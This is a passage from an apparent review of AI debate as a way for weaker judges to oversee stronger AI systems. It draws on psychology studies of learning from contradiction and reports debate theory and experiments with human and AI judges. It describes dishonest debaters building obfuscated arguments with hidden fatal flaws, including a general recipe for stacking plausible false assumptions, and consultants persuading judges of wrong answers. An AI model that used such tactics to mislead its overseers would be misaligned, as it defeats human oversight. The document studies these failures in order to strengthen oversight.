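Experiments with adults come closer to AI debate because the onlooker has to take a side. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) taught students how to evaluate scientific studies by having them talk with two animated characters, a tutor called Dr Williams and a fellow student called Chris. *Confusion*, a review chapter by D'Mello and Graesser (2014), describes these experiments and a third of the same kind.

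The tutor and student characters discussed short accounts of research with the learner, and many of the accounts had a flaw. *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) gives the example of a study of a diet pill that supposedly caused dramatic weight loss within a month. The question was whether the study had used a suitable control group. Sometimes both characters were right, sometimes both were wrong, and sometimes they contradicted each other and only the tutor or only the student was right. The learner then had to give an opinion.

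Learners could not safely side with the tutor every time, because the tutor was sometimes wrong, and they could not wait for the characters to agree. In both respects they were much more like judges than the children who watched the Play-Doh were.

The contradictions confused learners, as intended. Learners did not readily admit their confusion, but their answers to questions immediately after a contradiction showed it. Those who were confused learned substantially more from the contradictions than from discussions in which both characters were right. This advantage also appeared on transfer tests, where they had to find flaws in studies very different from the ones they had discussed. Learners who were not confused learned about as much from either kind of discussion.

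The researchers' explanation is close to Piaget's. Confusion makes people notice that something is wrong with what they think they know, and they learn by working out what it is. D'Mello and Graesser say that the benefit comes from this thinking, which confusion only prompts.

That caution is justified, because the researchers chose who would hear a contradiction but not who would be confused by it. People have to pay attention to notice that two characters can't both be right, and people who pay attention tend to learn more. Some of the benefit attributed to confusion may therefore come from attention. Confusion may also help people more when they already know enough to be puzzled.

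The timing of the benefit is a larger problem for a judge. The researchers identified confusion partly by how inaccurate and inconsistent the learners' answers were just after the characters had disagreed. At that point, the contradiction had made their answers less accurate than in the ordinary discussions, partly because a learner in those could answer correctly by going along with both characters. The learners improved only after the conversation had corrected every misleading statement. An AI debate ends with the verdict, so if the judge is still confused then, any deeper understanding will come too late.

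Who disagrees may matter too. In *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning* (2014), Lehman and Graesser point out that researchers have paid less attention to the expertise and relative status of the people or characters who contradict each other. A student who hears a tutor and a fellow student disagree has a reason to believe the tutor before weighing their arguments. Two AI debaters of equal standing give the judge no such reason, so the judge is likely to rely more on the arguments.

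Science videos provide a simpler version of the same idea. In 2008 the physicist Derek Muller and colleagues compared ordinary video explanations of Newton's laws with versions that included common misconceptions and corrected them. In one version, a student voiced the misconceptions in a conversation with a tutor. University students learned more from the versions with misconceptions. Schools Week's *Is confusion in the classroom really such a bad thing* quotes researchers who found that adding incorrect information was "essential for students" and worth its drawbacks.

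These viewers only watched, and nobody made them choose a side. But the videos stated the mistake that many viewers were likely to make, and then someone who knew better explained what was wrong with it. Weinstein's pairs could not be relied on to do either. A clear explanation can apparently make up for a passive audience, which would reconcile this result with Weinstein's. Bodlakova Ward's women also stated the children's mistake, but nobody corrected it.

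### Disagreement arranged for a decision maker

Managers and courts have long used organised disagreement to help somebody make a decision, which matters more in these cases than what anybody learns. In devil's advocacy, one person attacks a proposed plan but doesn't have to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, which the management scholar Richard Mason proposed for business planning in 1969, the decision maker hears a plan and a counterplan based on the same information but opposite assumptions. The debate is supposed to expose assumptions that nobody had noticed.

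Suppose a company is thinking of opening a shop in a new town. A devil's advocate might object that the sales forecast assumes no competitor will open nearby. In dialectical inquiry, someone would take the same forecast, assume that a competitor is coming, and argue for selling online instead. The manager then has two complete cases to choose between, like a judge in an AI debate, whereas devil's advocacy leaves only a weakened plan and perhaps no alternative.

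Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's unopposed recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry, in which each side defends a full answer, was less clear. This is mildly discouraging for AI debate, which also works this way, though AI debaters can attack the other answer as a devil's advocate would. The comparison with an unopposed expert is also useful because the judge is in much the same position in consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent.

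A devil's advocate doesn't have to believe the objections, and this may weaken them. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people came up with more original ideas after hearing someone who sincerely disagreed than after hearing someone playing the part. Listeners may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know it is someone's job to raise it, and a judge knows that this is the job of both AI debaters. But the finding may matter less here than in a meeting, because the judge needs to recognise the better of two answers and doesn't particularly need original ideas.

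A judge or juror may be biased before anybody speaks. In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing presentations reduce this bias. They first gave some participants an expectation about a case by having them read about similar ones. Participants then heard the evidence from either a single presenter or two, one for each side. Those with an expectation relied on it less when they heard two presenters.

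The children's experiments were not looking for this benefit. The second presenter only has to keep the decision maker from settling too early on the answer they expected, without teaching them anything general. The judge who has heard about the sailor's packed trunk could benefit in the same way. But reducing this bias doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because a second presenter may also argue the judge out of a first impression that was right.

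### Getting out of confusion

An onlooker who is asked to decide has a reason to think about a contradiction, but some people will think about it without resolving it. Lehman distinguishes productive confusion, which people resolve, from hopeless confusion, which they can't resolve because they lack the knowledge or motivation. Hopeless confusion tends to turn into frustration and then boredom.

D'Mello and Graesser saw the difference in an experiment that involved no disagreement. People read about how everyday devices work, and then about one that had stopped working, such as a lock whose bolt doesn't move when a person turns the key. They had to work out why. Afterwards they watched recordings of their own faces and rated how confused they were from moment to moment. Some people's confusion peaked and then faded as they began to find an explanation, while for others it kept rising slowly.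 The first group understood the devices better on a later test, although people with a better grasp of machinery would be more likely both to find the fault and to do well on the test.

People have long disagreed about how much help learners should get. Piaget's theory implies that learners need to struggle with a contradiction for a while, or they will never think hard about it. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky put more weight on guidance, which suggests breaking the problem into parts before the learner gives up. Kurt VanLehn and colleagues studied more than 100 hours of tutoring and noticed that physics students seldom learned a concept without first getting stuck, however much the tutor explained. They combined the two approaches, advising tutors to ask a stuck learner to reason towards an answer, then to ask for an explanation, and to give the solution only if the learner failed.

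Lehman asked 105 undergraduates to rate, on a six-point scale, how helpful various things would be when they were confused. They rated more information at 5.15, feedback on their answers at 4.88 and the correct answer at 4.82, but a short break at only 3.64. Lehman also looked at recordings of 50 sessions with experienced tutors, who most often responded to confusion by explaining the material directly. Giving learners the answer or explaining the material would be reasonable in a lesson, but a judge in AI debate can't ask for the correct answer and can get explanations only from the two debaters, who disagree about the material.

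Her last two experiments are therefore more relevant. She used the animated characters again and, after they contradicted each other, gave learners different kinds of help. Some help prompted learners to think, and some encouraged them to keep trying. Learners' effort affected whether they resolved their confusion. They learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the idea being discussed.

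To learn from a disagreement, an onlooker evidently has to be made to commit to an answer and then needs some way to resolve the contradiction. A judge in an AI debate always has to commit, since the debate ends with a verdict. Resolving the contradiction is harder, because in nearly all the experiments where onlookers did well, somebody who knew the answer supplied it. Botvin and Murray's groups had three conservers in them, the physics videos had a tutor, and in the conversations with Dr Williams and Chris every mistake was eventually corrected. The main exception is McBride's stories about length, where the children could find the answer by looking at both ends of the sticks. A judge will need something similar to examine, and enough time between the arguments to examine it.

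## How two opposing arguments are meant to help a judge

In theory, AI debate helps judges mainly by giving them something small enough to examine. The full case for an answer may be far too long for anyone to read, but debaters who argue well should narrow their disagreement to a single point that the judge can settle.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the protocol as a game:

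1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most that was true and useful.
5. The winner gets a reward, at the loser's expense.

Developers would run many debates and use the verdicts as rewards to train the debaters, so a system that kept losing with false answers should learn to give true ones. The debaters would learn from these rewards over many debates, not from each other's arguments. After training, the developers could stop at the second step and take the answer.

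In this version, the debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one. Experimenters usually make one debater argue for a wrong answer to test whether the judge will choose the right one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

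Nobody has listed everything that matters about the two places. If the Alaska debater had switched to Hawaii, it would have lost, because it would have been admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. Two friends planning a trip would welcome the new suggestion. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the rule against switching is unnatural for a discussion in which both sides learn from each other, but they are interested in debaters that already use the best arguments they can find.

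A judge may need to see only one line of argument because each debater steers towards the weakest point in its opponent's case. If a strong opponent can't find a weak point, there probably isn't one. An amateur who watches two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

### How a weak judge can check a huge calculation

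Irving and colleagues show how this works with the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a hundred.

The claimant has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and answers 15 for 1 to 50 and 11 for 51 to 100. The other debater, the challenger, knows that the second figure is wrong and points to it. The claimant then has to split that range in two and give a figure for each half, the challenger again points to the half with the wrong figure, and so on. After about seven rounds, a single number is left, perhaps 91, and the claimant has to claim it is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules against the claimant.

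The judge has added a few pairs of numbers and tested one. A debate about the first billion numbers would have taken about 30 rounds, because each round halves the range.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives one way to describe how much opposing arguments can help a judge. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm, H, that outputs yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

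| What the judge sees | When the answer is yes | Problems this covers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One argument, x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An argument and a reply, y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that may grow polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

With a single AI, the judge can handle problems for which there is an argument the judge can check (NP). With an opponent, the argument must also survive every possible reply. Given enough turns, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debating gives the right answer.

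"Optimal play" means that both debaters always make the best possible move, which may take unlimited computing power. H also never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

Under the same idealised conditions, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater that writes out an entire calculation and an opponent that points to one step that doesn't follow. If the calculation has a million simple logical steps, the judge reads about 20 bits (zeros or ones) to find out which step the opponent means. The judge can then check that step by reading just three more bits, which give its two inputs and its result.

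### A picture seen through a few cells

Irving and colleagues tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

One debater then argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted a success only if the correct digit beat every one. The success rate was 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. It fell to 74.4% and 59.7%, respectively, when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

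The judge reached more correct verdicts because the debaters showed it pixels that were more useful than random ones. The researchers left the network unchanged during the debates, so it was no better at recognising digits afterwards and would still have been right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels.

This experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it can't show that a second debater is necessary. A 2026 rerun added consultancy as a comparison. It divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one AI proposed an answer and chose all four cells, while in debate it chose two and an opponent chose the other two.

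Suppose the picture shows a 7 and the AI proposes 1. The AI reveals two cells from the long stroke, which would fit either digit. A consultant could reveal two more from the same stroke, but an opponent can show the bar across the top, which a 1 doesn't have.

The AI always proposed whichever answer would score best with the judge, which would be the correct one only if the judge was hard to fool. The table shows how often the AI proposed the correct answer. The last column gives the accuracy of the judge's average guess over every possible set of four cells, without any debaters.

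| Pictures | Consultancy | Debate | Judge's average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Animals and vehicles | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |

Debate beat consultancy on all three sets of pictures, but did about as well as the averaging. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the proposer from finding the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. That is useful, but much less than debate should do in theory.

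Debate's advantage over consultancy also disappeared when judges were trained on the cells that each protocol produced and told the proposed answer. Consultancy then reached 94.4% on the digits. Debate reached between 93.3% and 94.1% when each AI revealed its two cells together, and less than 89% when the AIs alternated. Perhaps an opponent protects a naive judge more than an experienced one. But training a judge this way requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for the questions debate is meant to settle. The pictures were also a limited test, because the debaters could show evidence but not reason about it.

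### Information and reorganisation

Disagreement could help a judge in two ways. The first is the information route, in which an opponent may expose an error or point to the decisive step, and the judge then applies reasoning he or she already had. The second is reorganisation, which the Geneva psychologists were looking for. Here the judge may come to reason differently, as the nonconservers did when they began to consider height and width together.

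In theory, debate helps by giving the judge information, while the judge's way of reasoning stays the same throughout. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, likewise describe two adversaries who expose each other's errors and so leave the judge with less to work out. In practice, an argument can both inform people and change how they reason. The adult who pointed to the other end of the ruler gave the children information, and some of them reorganised their thinking around it.

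The difference matters most for transfer to new problems. The judge who found out that 91 isn't prime gave a correct verdict, but would be no better at counting the primes up to 200 alone. If debate works through information, a judge's failure on a later test of new problems isn't evidence against it. Weinstein's watchers learned almost nothing from the pairs they watched, but that result is therefore less of a warning about debate than it seems. If a judge did better on new problems, that would show reorganisation, which the theory doesn't require or predict.

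Researchers rarely test judges this way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closer by measuring judges' accuracy on the relevant topics before and after the debate. This separates the debate's effect from what the judges already knew, but researchers would have to test the judges on new problems to find out whether they had learned to reason differently.

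Rebuttals also help in different ways on the two routes. On the information route, a rebuttal helps if it exposes a flaw in the last objection, as the mention of the express passport service did. Further argument adds nothing once the dispute has reached a claim the judge can check. If judges instead had to reorganise their thinking, the exchange itself should help, because it would keep making them reconcile two views.

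*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, on code and logic problems, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit as long as the judge checked the critic's claims. This fits the information route. But one critique is most likely to be enough when a judge can check it directly, so the result may not hold for questions where the judge needs a rebuttal to assess the critique.

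Judges who lack the relevant concepts are the hardest case, but they can sometimes reach a decision without those concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One of them then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this contradicts what the debater has already accepted.

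Irving and colleagues admit, however, that people often reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to apply mechanically. A debater facing a child who only counts the weights on the balance beam would first have to teach the child that distance matters, which requires the child to reorganise their reasoning. Similarly, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competitive debate in which the result depends mainly on the judge's own ability to choose between two answers.

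Even small steps can be hard to judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' assessments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also show that when people make mistakes, each added check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but a true claim more likely to be rejected.

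Many debate experiments avoid these difficulties by hiding something from the judge, such as a story or most of a picture. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This is convenient, but it favours the information route, because a judge who lacks only facts doesn't need new concepts.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The information route fails if the honest debater can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano found this in 2020 when they had people debate physics problems in front of human judges (*Debate update*). Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

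Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could also factor the number.

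The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges into smaller ones, so that a range the judge checks at random will almost certainly contain no factor, just as the dishonest debater said. The honest debater has offered a proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also has a mistake in it somewhere, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

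Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics debates, where an honest argument could also be long and depend on many steps. To side with the honest debater on one step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it.

They also describe a general recipe for obfuscation. The dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant, would support the answer, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this several times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to "prove" almost anything.

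Bryant's objection then applies to the honest debater, who knows that something is wrong but not what. A debater with unlimited computing power could always find the mistake. For debaters with limited power, Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes had been "overly optimistic", and that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the computing power to verify.

An honest debater can't always write out its whole case in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such a case can be impossibly long even when the AI's own calculation is short. Barnes and Christiano noticed that human experts, similarly, are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer they can't justify to a layperson step by step. Part of the experts' confidence comes from experience, which is hard to put into an argument.

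### Making the other side find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
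2. The prover divides the case for the answer into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator has rated it too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can decide.

In each round, the prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named and loses if the error was in the other direction. The size of the error determines how much the prover gains or loses.

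Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, but also estimates that they are not all true. If the judge could decide the subclaims directly, a prover that picked one and called 90% too low would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. Its average gain would be zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the mistake from both sides. A prover that knows all ten subclaims are true would gain 0.1 every time.

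This protects the estimator against obfuscation, but an honest prover can win only under certain assumptions. Its argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't have large effects on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors.

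Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. But in a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, a single mistake invalidates the proof, so ρ is 100. The protocol therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than for long chains of deduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker instead.

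The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, plus an extra amount that grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, so the prover can make only a few in each round.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the judge can't tell such a case from an obfuscated one. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and a method that rejects too many true answers would be of little use. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026 the researchers published a revised version of the paper after finding that an earlier definition of stability had caused an error in their main theorem.

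Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since removed the restriction to averages. In their protocol, the challenger either wins by showing that an argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim to dispute. Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or fail to support it, so a challenger that picks one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the claimant had said 50 of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The challenger can instead win by showing that this argument is too sensitive.

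The chance of catching a lie falls each time the debaters have to divide a claim. With a ρ of 4 and three divisions, it is at least one in 64. A challenger that had to check everything would face up to 99³ subclaims, or almost a million, so repeating the debate even a few hundred times is far less work. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on this class of problems without assumptions about how people reach their judgments.

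None of these protocols helps a judge who gets the final point wrong. The proofs treat human judgments as correct by definition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved.

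## What experiments with opposing AI debaters found

Only experiments can show how debate works with judges who make mistakes. Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. When the judge already has all the facts, or already has an opinion, the results vary between studies.

### Stories that the judge had not read

Most of the early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories, like the question about the sailor. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write the arguments and found that one or two rounds did not help judges answer more accurately.

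Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). People again played the debaters, who had the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the judges' mistakes under consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence.

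In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% in a simple baseline. For weaker AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, which suggests that extra skill helped the side with the true answer more than its opponent.

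The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that when the judge saw the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Much of debate's early success therefore came from the simplest form of the information route, in which debaters show the judge the right quotation.

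### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* began with no strong opinion on the questions, but supervisors of AI systems will often have one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a subject on which people disagree, COVID-19, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half of whom accepted mainstream science about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of it.

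Each participant judged several claims from a set of 121, such as whether homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. For each claim, they said whether it was true and how sure they were, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. They could ask questions in both conditions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the debaters and the consultant and had scientific sources to cite. The researchers analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

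| Judge's views on COVID-19 | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, not significant), but only because consultancy affected the two groups differently. A test of whether prior beliefs changed the effect of the protocol was also not significant. In the published version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report an overall advantage for human judges of between 4 and 10 points.

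In 223 of the consultancy sessions, the consultant opposed the judge's first answer, and the judge switched in about 133. Judges switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. They could evidently tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a single AI arguing for a wrong answer still won about half the time. Some of these judges may have capitulated and others may have found the argument convincing, but the figures don't distinguish between the two.

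A second debater kept many judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges who were unsure of a correct first answer, 12% abandoned it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Among the most confident judges, the figures were 13% and 27%. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting wrong answers. Confident judges who started out wrong corrected themselves somewhat more often after a consultancy (42%) than after a debate (33%), but that difference could be due to chance.

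Debate's advantage over consultancy also comes partly from the experimental setup, because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, while in every debate one debater argues for the right one. A consultant that chose its own answer would be right more often and harder for debate to beat. The seven-point improvement on the judges' own first answers therefore better measures what debate added than the ten-point lead over consultancy.

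Rahman and colleagues also measured the judges' calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

The debates seem to have influenced judges mostly by giving them information. When the researchers had two language models classify the debaters' tactics, both models found that debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates and seldom used stories or appeals to emotion. Judges heard facts and sources that were probably new to them. But nobody later tested the judges on claims they had not discussed, so the experiment could not have detected a change in how the judges reason.

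### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, covers ten unfamiliar subjects, including supersonic airliners, quantum computers and lab-grown models of embryos. People tend to have weaker opinions about subjects they have barely heard of, and anyone supervising an advanced AI will encounter many such subjects. The study includes judgments from 507 people, some of whom took part in group discussions.

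Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have, or have not, built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, or that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. They answered again after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

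Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, people could question a single copy of the same model, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report work out to these numbers of people:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
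| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, unlike the small decline after consultancy. But the debate group happened to start ten points lower, so more of its members had a wrong answer to correct. If the 23 people who changed their minds had done so at random, 13 or 14 of them would have ended up with the right answer. 19 did, so the low start explains only part of the gain. The low start matters more when comparing the two protocols. Their final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

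The changes of mind follow the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. People corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers after consultancy and 19 of 54 after debate, so debate was, if anything, slightly worse at correcting errors. The large difference was among people who had been right at first. After consultancy, 18 of 41 gave up their correct answer, compared with only four of 38 after debate.

People's general beliefs still made a difference to their answers after the debate. Among those who had first believed the true general statement, correct answers to the specific question rose from 62% to 70%. Among those who had first believed the false one, they rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half still chose the wrong answer after reading the case for the right one. The groups were too small for either gain to be statistically significant on its own.

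Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. People who were very confident after a debate were right more often than others. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers from people who were at least 85% sure. These people made up just over a quarter of the sample, so a developer who kept only their verdicts would discard most of the data.

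Judges who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain more from debate, but the difference was only about four points and was not significant, no matter where the line between low and high confidence was drawn. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among judges who were initially wrong, 62% of the least confident corrected themselves after a debate, compared with 33% of the most confident. Nobody has yet tested the effect of confidence directly by raising or lowering it before judges read. A larger gain for less confident judges would fit the information route, because people who know little about a question have a lot to learn and no firm answer to give up.

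### A question that the debaters never discussed

Carro and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the Geneva psychologists relied on. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. In all, 58.43% of them chose correctly, which Carro and colleagues take to suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions.

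The evidence for that is weak. The 58.43% score is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, which would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in seven. This group had scored 50.56% on the earlier question, before reading anything, but the two questions were different, so the rise may only mean that the later one was easier.

Carro and colleagues rely instead on a comparison with the people who answered the same question before and after the debate. Those people finished at 57.6%, so the scores are almost identical. But the true difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. That range is wide enough that debate could help a good deal with the question discussed and not at all with a new one.

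Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. The researchers told each debater to argue in line with either the true or the false general statement throughout. A reader who learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers in the 1970s could use that fact and ordinary reasoning to work out that an accident in 2000 probably involved a commercial flight. When a child who has argued about juice goes on to conserve clay, no fact about the juice supplies the answer. A comparable test for judges would give them problems in which the facts are new but the same kind of mistake is tempting.

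### AI models as judges

Developers would like to use AI judges because human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, after first asking each model for its own answer. The table shows six of these models when they had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
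| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are significant. The models had much more knowledge of these subjects than the human judges did, so debate gave them less new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. That also fits the results for the AI judges in Khan's experiment, which could not have had prior information about the stories.

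The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to follow them. This would match what Kenton and colleagues found about judges that are much weaker than the debaters or identical to them. But the people in the study were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still benefited, so the gap alone doesn't explain the results. Kenton and colleagues suggested another possible explanation, that developers train models to answer questions directly and judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for them.

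The researchers also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly with the true belief, from 91% to 93%, and got worse with the false belief, from 13% to 8%. Consultancy had the reverse effect, lowering its score with the true belief from 92% to 75% and raising it with the false belief from 11% to 21%. Perhaps a judge with a firm view can always find support in a debate, because one of the two debaters agrees with it. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief did move towards the truth, from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models both to argue from a point of view and to change it if they met strong reasons, so some of these results may depend on which instruction a model gave more weight to.

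Rahman and colleagues got better results by assigning beliefs to AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and opinions of each human participant, and these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters also knew the judge's profile. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile 69.8%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy. AI judges can benefit from debate, but a developer would have to test whether a particular judge does on a particular kind of question.

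### A critic who knows better than the judge

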